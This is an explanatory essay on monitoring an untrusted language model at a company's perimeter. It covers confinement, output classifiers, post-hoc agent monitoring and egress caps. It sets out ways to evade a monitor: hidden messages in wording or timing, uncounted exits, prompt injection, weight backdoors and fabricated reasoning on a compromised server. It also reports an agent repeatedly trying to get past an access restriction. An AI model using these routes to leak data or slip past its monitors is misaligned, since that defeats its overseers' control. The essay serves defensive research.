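# Trusted monitoring of an untrusted language model inside a company: the perimeter model and its assumptions

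## What the perimeter model is and what it assumes

The perimeter model is a security arrangement for a company that wants to use a language model it has reason to doubt. The company lets the language model work inside its sensitive zone, the part of its systems that holds what must not leak or be damaged. It puts its protection at the perimeter, the boundary of that zone, where a trusted monitor checks outgoing data and the company can limit or stop it. The monitor may be a program, a second model or a person. The language model is treated as untrusted, meaning the company plans as if the model might be working against it. The main concern is exfiltration, the movement of protected data out of the zone without permission. Computer scientists were already working on the same problem in the early 1970s, when they called it the confinement problem, and much of their vocabulary still applies.

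### The drug company and the people around it

A drug company running a clinical trial might use a language model from an outside supplier to answer questions from participating hospitals, such as whether a patient with weak kidneys may stay on the drug, how to store a batch that arrived warm, or what the last safety review concluded. The model searches the internal trial files and drafts a reply, and a monitor checks every reply before it goes out. The files hold patient records, interim results that could move the share price, and the list of which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo. Whether a given patient receives the drug is a single yes or no, so a very small leak can do serious damage.

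The model may read the files and write drafts, and the company relies on it only to be useful. The monitor reads each draft and passes it, blocks it or holds it for a person. The company trusts the monitor with that decision and also with the contents of every draft, including any secrets. Staff set the monitor's rules, review the drafts it holds and run the servers, so the company trusts them with nearly everything.

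The company trusts the supplier to deliver a model that can do the work, but it did not watch the training and cannot vouch for what went into it. The hospitals are the outside receivers. They are entitled to answers about their own patients, but not to other hospitals' records or the interim results. The company does not control who reads a message after it reaches a hospital, or what the hospitals write in their own messages.

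The drug company in this example runs the model on its own machines. If it sent its files to the supplier's servers instead, the supplier would have them before the monitor had read a single reply. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a supplier who hosts a model needs no hidden backdoor to keep the prompts that customers send. Matsuoka adds that a model on a local machine with no network connection cannot "phone home" by itself, even if its weights encode malicious intent. A perimeter is attractive because the company has only one place to guard if the model's replies are the only way information can leave.

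### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

In security, a "trusted" component is one that the system depends on, whether or not it deserves that trust. Anderson's *Security Engineering* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is "one whose failure can break the security policy" and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example is an NSA employee seen in an airport toilet selling key material to a Chinese diplomat. Unless the agency authorized the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy.

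Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, writes that trusted components "are those that can hurt you". In 1980s usage, trustworthy components were those that came with evidence that they would not hurt you. Gollmann complains that people keep confusing the two meanings. An industry glossary of 2004, for example, defined a "root of trust" as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehavior. The same glossary then described platforms built on such components as trustworthy, although needing a component to behave well is not evidence that it will.

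The drug company's monitor is therefore trusted from the day the company installs it at the exit, however good or bad it is. Somebody still has to establish with evidence whether it is trustworthy. The company depends in the same way on the operating system underneath the monitor, the network rules that force traffic through it, and the people who can change its settings. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria called the whole collection a trusted computing base. Gollmann points out that such bases require trust but do not guarantee it.

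### Three ways the insider can be compromised

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose that organizations treat a model in this position like an employee with access. The US government definitions they draw on describe an insider as someone with authorized access who does harm with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition therefore covers both a model that pastes the wrong patient's record into a reply by mistake (a "spill") and one that leaks deliberately. Pistillo and colleagues write about national security agencies, and they grant that misbehavior in adversarial tests does not show that a model will misbehave in deployment. Their framing still applies to a drug company because it depends on access, which the model has there too.

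The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the risks into three classes in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): attacks through data, either during training or in use; deliberately placed backdoors; and uncompromised models whose behavior still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. For a defender at the perimeter, it is more useful to ask where the fault is, because the repair depends on it.

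The fault may be in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The model then has a hidden tendency that doesn't show in ordinary use and appears only under some condition. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly changed with model size. Those backdoors triggered only low-stakes behavior, so the experiment is much better evidence of how little access an attacker needs than of how much damage would follow.

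Training data is also only one way a fault can enter a model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and through poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that small changes to a model can implant a hidden backdoor without retraining. The drug company therefore can't rely on the supplier's honesty alone, because a fault may have entered before or after the supplier handled the model. Training may also have produced the fault without anybody intending it, but whether it was intended makes no difference to monitoring at the exit.

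Text that a sound model reads can still hijack it. In this attack, called prompt injection, a hospital's message or a document planted in the trial files contains an instruction, and the model follows it as though it came from the company. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why there may never be a complete fix. A language model takes in commands and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged assistant that an outsider can talk into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

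The test results fit that account. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, so none can be treated as immune, but this does not show how often attacks would succeed in ordinary hospital correspondence. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not always harder to hijack. A hijack of this kind normally ends with the task, unless the text that caused it is saved in a memory or a settings file that the model loads again later. Matsuoka counts that as a separate case because replacing the model would not remove it.

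Finally, the model may be sound and the text it reads may be harmless, while an intruder controls the server that runs it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The intruder can return manipulated answers or hide stolen data inside ordinary-looking ones (steganography), so the replies that leave the server are no longer the model's own. The paper is concerned with a developer losing its model's weights rather than a customer losing its trial files, but the intruder controls the server in both cases.

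Matsuoka observes that faults in different places can produce the same trace and the same data loss but require different evidence and repairs. If the drug company finds part of the placebo list in an outgoing letter, it cannot tell from the letter alone whether to replace the model, purge a document from its files or rebuild a server.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) sets out the underlying problem. It describes a customer, a program with data to protect, and a service, a possibly untrustworthy program that the customer calls. Even if the customer controls which of its data the service can reach, the service can still harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking, i.e. transmitting the customer's input to the service's owner.

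Lampson saw no general technical cure for bad performance short of certifying the program. But bad performance produces incorrect outputs, which the customer can use as evidence in a claim for restitution. A leak generally leaves no evidence, because the customer still has its data, the service has returned a correct answer, and the copy is somewhere the customer cannot look. This difference is a good reason to spend the effort on leaks. It is smaller for the drug company than for Lampson's customer, though, because a wrong dose in a reply is evidence only if somebody at the hospital knows the right one.

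Confinement in this sense is a strong requirement because it must hold for any program. A confined program may stop working or be caught trying to leak data, but it must not succeed. Lampson lists seven ways a service could leak data. It can remember the data until its owner calls it. It can write the data to a permanent file that the owner reads later, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted. It can send a message to the owner's program. It can encode information in the bill for its work. It can signal through the locks that prevent two programs from using the same file at once. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the message from changes in the system's performance.

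These fall into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are whatever the system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are things that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on the system's load.

Lampson's rules first require that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, meaning that the program calls no other program, is then enough to confine it. Lampson calls this quite impractical, since even a request to the operating system (the "supervisor") is a call and can leak information.

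The workable confinement rule is transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson warns that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write because some of the paths through which information can leak are obscure.

Masking requires that the customer determine everything the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. Lampson notes that a customer can determine even its own bill, absurd as that seems, because purchase orders work this way: the vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may turn the job down. For covert channels, the supervisor must enforce the customer's specification, slowing the program down if necessary. Where that takes too many resources, Lampson suggests bounding the channel's capacity instead.

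### The reply as a legitimate channel

In Lampson's terms, the drug company is the customer and the model is the service. The "owner" is whoever stands to gain from the compromise, e.g. an intruder on the server or the author of a hijacking text. Files that the model can write and outsiders can read are storage channels, and the model's timing and its load on shared machines are covert channels. The reply to the hospital is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, because the service must deliver it to somebody outside to be of any use. The company cannot close that channel without giving up the work.

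Total isolation is as impractical here as it was in 1973. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining the code that AI agents run, attributes the danger to the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating externally, all in a single context. The drug company has all three at once: its trial files are private data, the hospitals' messages are untrusted content, and the replies are external communication. Confining one process does not break the combination, because a legitimate step in the work often needs all three.

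A reply also carries far more information than a bill. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". According to Purdue University's lecture *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Steven Lipner went further two years later. He concluded that a system could close its storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, and that covert channels were the real problem. That was reasonable for bills, but a letter to a doctor is several paragraphs of free prose with many acceptable wordings, and no standard form will shrink it to tens of bits and leave it useful.

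Masking fails for a related reason. To determine each reply in advance, the company would have to know the answer, and then it would not need the model. The perimeter model instead uses inspection, in which a monitor reads what the model writes and decides whether to allow it. This is weaker than masking, which prevents a service from encoding a message by leaving it no choice about what it sends out. An inspected model can still encode a message in any choices the monitor allows.

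One arrangement is closer to what Lampson imagined, a trusted intermediary that computes the bill automatically from the vendor's specification. A trusted machine does something similar for a reply when it runs the same model again on the same question. The comparison holds only if the specification itself can be trusted. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme gives no defense against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior. A second run of such a model would produce the same reply as the first.

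Lampson's other rules apply more easily. A memoryless model would answer each hospital's question without notes from the previous one. Transitivity requires the search tools and databases the model calls to be either trusted or confined with it. The monitor takes the place of Lampson's supervisor and can't be confined, because its job is to let information out.

### Four assumptions

With the channel open and masking out of reach, the protection depends on four assumptions.

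1. Everything that leaves the zone passes the monitor. This condition is complete mediation. It fails if there is an exit that nobody counted, such as a shared folder, or if information travels in the timing of the replies and not in their words.
2. The monitor can recognize harm. A placebo list pasted into a letter is easy to spot, and the same list in a coded choice of words may look like any other letter.
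3. The monitor is itself sound. Nobody has tampered with it, and the text it reads does not hijack it. If the monitor is a language model, David C's argument about confusable deputies applies to it too.
4. The harm has to cross the boundary. If the company also let the model update the trial files, a falsified record would do its damage with no message going out. By the NSA's definition the company would then be trusting the model with the accuracy of its records, whatever label it had given the model.

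Complete mediation and a sound monitor are old requirements. Designers of military systems wanted the "reference monitor", which decides whether to allow each access request, to be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and small enough to test thoroughly. Recognizing harm is a newer requirement. A reference monitor gets a definite answer by comparing permissions with a rule, but the drug company's monitor has to judge what a letter reveals.

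### Four views on where protection should sit

Matsuoka writes the conditions for a successful leak as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R: access to a secret, a trigger that sets off the behavior, authority to act, an exit, and a receiver able to decode what arrives. All five must hold at once, so a defender can stop the leak by reliably removing any one of them. People who accept this model can still disagree about which condition to target.

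Three of the views place the safeguard at the exit. The first is that the monitor should check each outgoing message and stop the harmful ones, similar to the continuous monitoring and prompt blocking that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. The second follows Lampson's less demanding alternative, which is to cap how much data can leave in a given time so that an undetected leak stays small. The third, held by Rinberg and colleagues, is that a trusted machine should re-run the model and check that each reply is what the model would have produced.

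The remaining view puts the controls inside the zone, where they limit what the model can read and do. NIST mentions least privilege (giving each component only the access its task needs) and zero trust architecture among the cybersecurity practices that organizations already apply to agents. David C likewise prioritizes fixed safeguards on the system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. How well the older practices will work for agents is unsettled. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents to NIST that cybersecurity fundamentals remain relevant to agents but will need adapting to be sufficient.

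## The case for a monitor that judges each outgoing message

Wherever the fault is in the system, the placebo list has not leaked until it reaches somebody outside the company. A monitor that checks outgoing messages therefore only has to stop the one containing the list, and doesn't need to identify the fault. Whoever repairs the system can do that later.

The monitor also has less to review if it judges outgoing messages rather than every step. To answer one question about a warm batch, the model might open forty files and run a dozen searches, nearly all of them ordinary, and then write a four-paragraph letter. The monitor can also use the letter and its address to judge steps that were ambiguous on their own. For example, the model may properly open a patient's record to answer that patient's hospital, but opening it to answer a different hospital is a breach. The company can usually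 hold a letter for ten minutes without much trouble, but it can't recall one from a hospital's inbox.

A monitor that checks outgoing messages doesn't depend on the model's supplier. The company can replace the model with a newer version and keep the same monitor, or tighten the monitor's rules without retraining anything.

### From the reference monitor to the guard

Military computing has a long tradition of this kind of checkpoint. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which a different Anderson from the author of *Security Engineering* wrote for the US Air Force, brought the reference monitor into general use. Engineers remember the requirements for such a mechanism by the acronym NEAT:

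- Non-bypassable: no route to the protected thing avoids the mechanism. The drug company's model server would need to have no network connection except the one that runs through the monitor.
- Evaluable: the mechanism is simple enough for people to analyze and test completely.
- Always invoked: the mechanism runs on every request. A company can fail here without leaving any route around the monitor, for example if the monitor reads letters but skips their attachments.
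- Tamper-proof: nobody without authority can change the mechanism or its rules.

A mechanism that meets all four requirements will enforce its policy correctly no matter what the programs around it do, which is what a defender wants when one of those programs is an untrusted model. Evaluability is especially important because somebody has to check that the other three hold. It also takes a lot of work. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria demanded a full reference monitor only at their highest levels. Microsoft built one into Windows NT, but it is not clear that anybody outside the company has verified its properties.

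The guard, a device between a protected network and a less protected one, applies this idea to messages. Engineers began building guards in the late 1970s to remove sensitive material from data leaving classified systems. A guard examines the information itself, while a firewall limits which services can communicate across a boundary. The guard communicates with each network separately and transfers only content that passes its checks. An early example, the ACCAT guard, exported email from a classified system through a human reviewer. Later mail guards automated the decision by comparing addresses with an approved list, checking the message's security label against the recipient's clearance, filtering attachments by type and verifying digital signatures. Designers kept the checking software small and separate from the more complicated network software, so that a fault in the network software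 could not let data bypass the checks.

The drug company can't rely on message labels, as automatic guards could, because the untrusted model would attach them. A person or a program has to read the letter itself, and a program that can judge four paragraphs of medical prose is a large language model, which nobody knows how to test completely.

The ACCAT guard suggests a way to live with this. It relied on the judgment of a human reviewer, whom nobody could evaluate completely either, but engineers could build the mechanism that held mail until the reviewer approved it to a high standard. The drug company can divide the work similarly, with a small gate that holds every letter and a separate judge, human or machine, that decides which letters the gate releases. Only the gate can meet all four requirements, so the claim that the exit needs only a small, well-understood checker is true of the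 gate but not of the judge. The protection still depends on how good the judge's decisions are.

### What the judge may see and do

The company has to decide how much the judge sees and what the judge may do with a letter.

| Choice | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the final text only | Cheap, and gives hostile text the fewest ways to reach the monitor | Can't tell whether this recipient was entitled to this answer |
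| Sees the text and the task | Can compare the reply with the question and with who asked it | More to read, and the question may contain hostile instructions |
| Sees the model's reasoning and tool calls | Shows which files the model opened and often why | The monitor now holds many more secrets, and later models' reasoning may be harder to interpret |
| Sees the model's internal activations | Costs almost nothing extra, and can raise an alarm while the model is still writing | Requires access to the model's internals, and detects only what its builders trained it to detect |
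| Passes the message | No delay | A mistake is final |
| Blocks it | Prevents the harm | A false alarm denies a hospital its answer |
| Delays it | Leaves time for a slower check, or for comparison with other letters | Urgent questions have to wait |
| Rewrites it | Can remove a detail and still deliver an answer | May change the meaning |
| Sends it to a person | Brings judgment to cases a program can't settle | Slow and expensive, and the person sees the secrets too |
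| Reviews it afterwards | Allows a stronger model and the full record, and delays nobody | The letter has already gone |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A small classifier called a probe can read them for signs of a particular kind of content or behavior.

How much a monitor should see depends on where the fault is. The reasoning, tool calls and activations all come from the server that runs the model, so an intruder who controls that server could fabricate them. The monitor can still see the final text exactly as the hospital would receive it, even if the intruder has altered that text. The company can also copy the hospital's question before it reaches the server. The question and the final text are therefore the most a monitor can see without having to trust the server. Any further information helps mainly when the model is faulty or hijacked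 but the server is sound.

### A warden who reads and a warden who rewrites

Unlike the other actions, rewriting a message can work even when the monitor has detected nothing. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the underlying situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through letters that the warden reads. The warden will stop any letter written in cipher, so they have to hide the plan inside letters that look innocent. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel. The warden also hopes to trick the prisoners with forged letters. They expect this, so they will write only if they are allowed to authenticate what they send.

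Later work on hidden messages distinguishes a passive warden, who only reads messages, from an active one, who may also alter them. Unlike a passive warden, an active one can destroy a hidden message without recognizing it. American postal censors did this in the Second World War when they deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail, and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the exact word had mattered.

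A monitor that only passes or blocks letters is a passive warden, and a message hidden too well for any reader to spot will get past it. The drug company could make the monitor an active warden by having a trusted model restate every letter in its own words. This would be a weak form of Lampson's masking, because the untrusted model would still choose which facts to include and in what order, unless the rewriter changed those too. The company can alter messages more freely than Simmons's warden, whose prisoners insisted on authentication that would expose any alteration. The company does not have to let its model sign letters, and the hospital expects a letter from the company but has no claim to the model's exact words.

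Rewriting a message can make it inaccurate. A censor could replace "dead" with "deceased" without changing the news, but a program that rewrites "every 12 hours" as "twice a day" has changed a dosing instruction. Someone then has to check the rewritten letter against the original, and the company has added a second program whose mistakes can reach patients.

Having the model change its own reply avoids some of this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "response steering", in which the system adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier flags, for example, a possible request for malware. The model then writes a different reply. Steering makes sense when the user is under suspicion and the model is trustworthy. It suits the drug company poorly, because the company would be asking a model it distrusts to correct itself.

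### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's output classifiers are the closest widely used equivalent to a monitor that judges each outgoing message. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes language models that read another model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only information about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that might be permissible but were close to harmful. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Vetted customers with a legitimate need can get exemptions. Anthropic also runs slower offline monitors, which judge better because they have more time and computing power but can't intervene immediately.

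A monitor that blocks messages has to keep false alarms rare, or people can't work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an early version of its system on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that a redesigned system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

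The first change was to the classifier's input. The older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output alone. The new one evaluates the output together with the prompt that led to it. Testers whom Anthropic paid to break the systems found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate roughly halved. With only two failures against the new design, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller. An improvement is plausible, though, because some replies look harmless until one knows the question. Evaluating both together used about 50% more compute than the old system.

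Cunningham and colleagues saved far more compute than that by splitting the judging into two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a second one that uses more compute. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers the second, the first can be oversensitive without annoying users. The first version sent about a tenth of the traffic to the second stage and, together with other engineering improvements, cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The final version uses a probe on the model's activations as its first stage and needs about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that read prompt and output together. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

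These results show that it is practical for a company to judge free text before it leaves, but they apply only partly to the drug company. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon are harmful whoever receives them, and so is the placebo list while the trial is running. A patient's record is harmful only if it reaches someone who is not entitled to it, so for every letter the drug company's judge needs information about who is asking and what they are entitled to.

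The suspect is also different, because Anthropic's testers were users trying to get forbidden material out of a model that was not working against the company. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, reports that the activation probes leading developers now use were designed to catch misuse by users, and that their builders did not address a model that learns to evade them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) does report probes that detect one kind of misbehavior by the model itself, cheating to score well on a task, in real time. Such cheating is closer to the leaking the drug company fears than a user's forbidden question is, but it is still a different behavior.

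### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choices for the AI agents that write code inside the company. The agents can use some company systems and can sometimes read the code of the safeguards around them, so OpenAI is in much the same position as the drug company. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March 2026. After a session ends, a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole record, including the messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The monitor assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity, and people see only the cases it flags.

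By then the system had run for five months over tens of millions of trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps on a task. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest was in custom or local setups. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators later put coverage at 99.2% for the internal Codex agents and at 75% to 94% for agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models.

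About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden aims. OpenAI says serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes, but Tarre says 30 minutes is how long the monitor takes to review a finished session.

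The absence of top-level alerts is encouraging, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, but this is a fairly weak test, since employees report what they happen to notice. OpenAI's use of the findings is better evidence of the monitor's value. When one agent kept trying to get past an access restriction, the company found that its own instructions had encouraged the behavior. It changed the wording, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

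Reviewing sessions afterwards suits code better than letters. A company can often undo a bad change to its code, so an alert half an hour later may come soon enough. If the drug company learned half an hour later that a letter contained part of the placebo list, it could investigate and warn people, but the hospital would still have the list. OpenAI regards faster review as an improvement and hopes eventually to check some actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered successor that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. Like Anthropic's cascade, it runs the checks that use fewer resources first.

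### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

Both companies use human attention sparingly because false alerts can far outnumber true ones when harmful trajectories are rare. In an invented example, a monitor reads 10 million trajectories, 10 of which are harmful. It detects 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 8 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real.

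In general, if *b* is the share of items that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful items that the monitor detects and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When harm is this rare, the reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, *f*. Perfect detection would raise the number of true alerts from 8 to 10 and barely change the workload. Cutting *f* to a hundredth of its value would leave 8 true alerts among about 100 false ones. At five minutes an alert, that would reduce the reading time from about 830 hours to about 9.

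A second monitor can have much the same effect. If a slower, stronger monitor reviews the first one's alerts, dismissing 99% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the true ones, people receive about 100 false alerts and 7 true ones. The two monitors have to make different mistakes, because a second monitor that flags the same harmless messages as the first will dismiss few of the false alerts. The second monitor also can't catch the 2 harmful trajectories that the first one missed.

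OpenAI's figures of a thousand moderate alerts among tens of millions of trajectories give a rate of fewer than one in 10,000, well below the rate in the example. The monitor could be very precise, or its alert threshold could be high, causing it to miss more. It is impossible to tell which without a measured miss rate.

A cheaper method makes the opposite trade-off. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude model judge the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harms that both miss. In the example above, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms, which is acceptable for a first stage but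 far too many for people to read. A company that distrusts its model also would not want that model to judge its own conversations.

If the drug company sends 200 letters a day, a monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate will hold a harmless letter about once every five days. Even at 1%, it would hold only two a day. Most alerts would still be false, but one employee could read them all in a morning. The company can therefore set its monitor to flag messages far more readily than a developer with millions of sessions to check could, and it can hold each flagged letter until a person has read it.

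## The case for limiting how much data can leave

A monitor that judges letters stops only the leaks it recognizes. The drug company could also set an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the sensitive zone in a day. The device that enforces the limit only has to count the data going out. An encrypted file that no reviewer could open counts toward the day's allowance, and so does a message hidden in a letter's wording, because it has to leave as part of the letter.

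A counter that limits how much data leaves is easier to trust than a monitor that judges the content. The counter doesn't interpret the data, so no text can manipulate it into ignoring the limit. Engineers can also make it small enough to test completely. If it runs on separate hardware, it works equally well whether the problem is in the model's weights, in a planted document or on the server.

The cap also guarantees a limit on how much can leak, which no judge can do. If the cap is *C* bytes a day and the company needs *D* days to notice a leak, at most *C* × *D* bytes can leave through the counted channel before then, however well the leak is disguised. If *C* × *D* is less than *S*, nobody can steal all of an *S*-byte asset through that channel in that time. The company has to estimate *C*, *D* and *S*, but it doesn't have to guess what a harmful message would look like.

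### The 1985 thresholds

Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, but gave no figure for how much is acceptable.

The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria supplied figures in a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It was concerned with computers shared by people with different security clearances, where a program handling secret data might signal to a program belonging to somebody not cleared to see it. The chapter gives three rates:

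- Above 100 bits per second, a covert channel counts as "high" bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could print it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Such channels are often deeply embedded in a system's design, and slowing them further could cost a great deal.
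- Above 1 bit every 10 seconds, the system should be able to record use of the channel where possible. Recording doesn't slow the system down, and it lets administrators detect and correct a serious leak.

None of these figures comes from an estimate of the harm a leak would do. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, identifies the terminals as ASR-33 teletypes and adds that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe 1 bit per second as a mandatory limit for designs in the higher security classes, but Millen recalls the figures only as guidelines, which fits the chapter's wording better.

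One bit per second adds up to about 11 KB a day, or five letters of 2,000 characters. The drug company's 200 daily letters come to about 400 KB, or 37 bits per second, so its entire legitimate output would fall well below the 1985 threshold for a high-bandwidth leak.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced a cap to protect a much larger asset, its model weights. Its egress bandwidth controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control more unusual and experimental than many of the others it introduced, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights.

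The size of the model's weights helps the defender, because a thief who has broken into the right machine still has to move an enormous file through the network. Sending it quickly creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block, and sending it slowly enough to avoid notice takes a long time.

Anthropic described its controls in 2025 as preliminary, and its security program still had exceptions and bypasses to resolve. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. The company also said it might eventually have to move the weights to airgapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the limits were a step toward this. Even before the limits were low, introducing them improved the company's ability to detect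 and respond to intrusions, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and how.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that the limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. Neither document gives the actual rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The 2026 report still excluded nation-state attackers with novel methods and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Those are probably the attackers best able to spread a theft over several months.

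Anthropic's next report still included egress limits among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security practitioners. Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so egress limits may be one of them.

A cap on network traffic also does not stop someone with physical access to the machines from stealing the model's weights. In an online exchange with Anthropic staff, Habryka argued that executives at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models could get such access. The staff replied that Anthropic's protections extended to its cloud deployments, but that its policy did not cover theft backed by a provider's executives.

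### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe the strength of their security using a scale from RAND, a US nonprofit research institution. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set it out in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. As Rinberg and colleagues summarize the five levels, a system at each one can probably stop the following attackers:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
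| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most cyber-capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The claim for SL5, that such a system could "plausibly" stop these operations, is more tentative than the others. The report also identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and recommends a preliminary benchmark system for each level, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

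The levels describe a company's security as a whole, so a company can't reach any of them with a cap alone. A cap is probably most useful at the upper levels, where the company has to assume that some intruders will get in and wants the theft to take as long as possible. Rinberg and colleagues hope to help developers move from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft of weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

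Some work since 2024 urges developers to reach the higher security levels. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to achieve SL5. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's February 2026 policy names SL4 and recommends that the industry protect weights even against a company's own chief executive.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to a different asset, defining five levels for protecting the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. Some of these insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. RAND contrasts them with weights, which a developer can keep in one place and secure there. Its central recommendation for insights is compartmentalization, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and who can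 see it. This control operates inside the zone, which makes sense for an asset so small that a cap on outgoing data would not delay its theft.

### Large files and short secrets

Suppose a developer has a 1 TB weight file and allows 10 GB a day to leave. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to take the file. If the developer reviewed its traffic every week, it could catch the theft after at most 70 GB, or 7% of the file, had left. The calculation should use the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief. If a compressed version a quarter of the size worked nearly as well, the theft would take 25 days.

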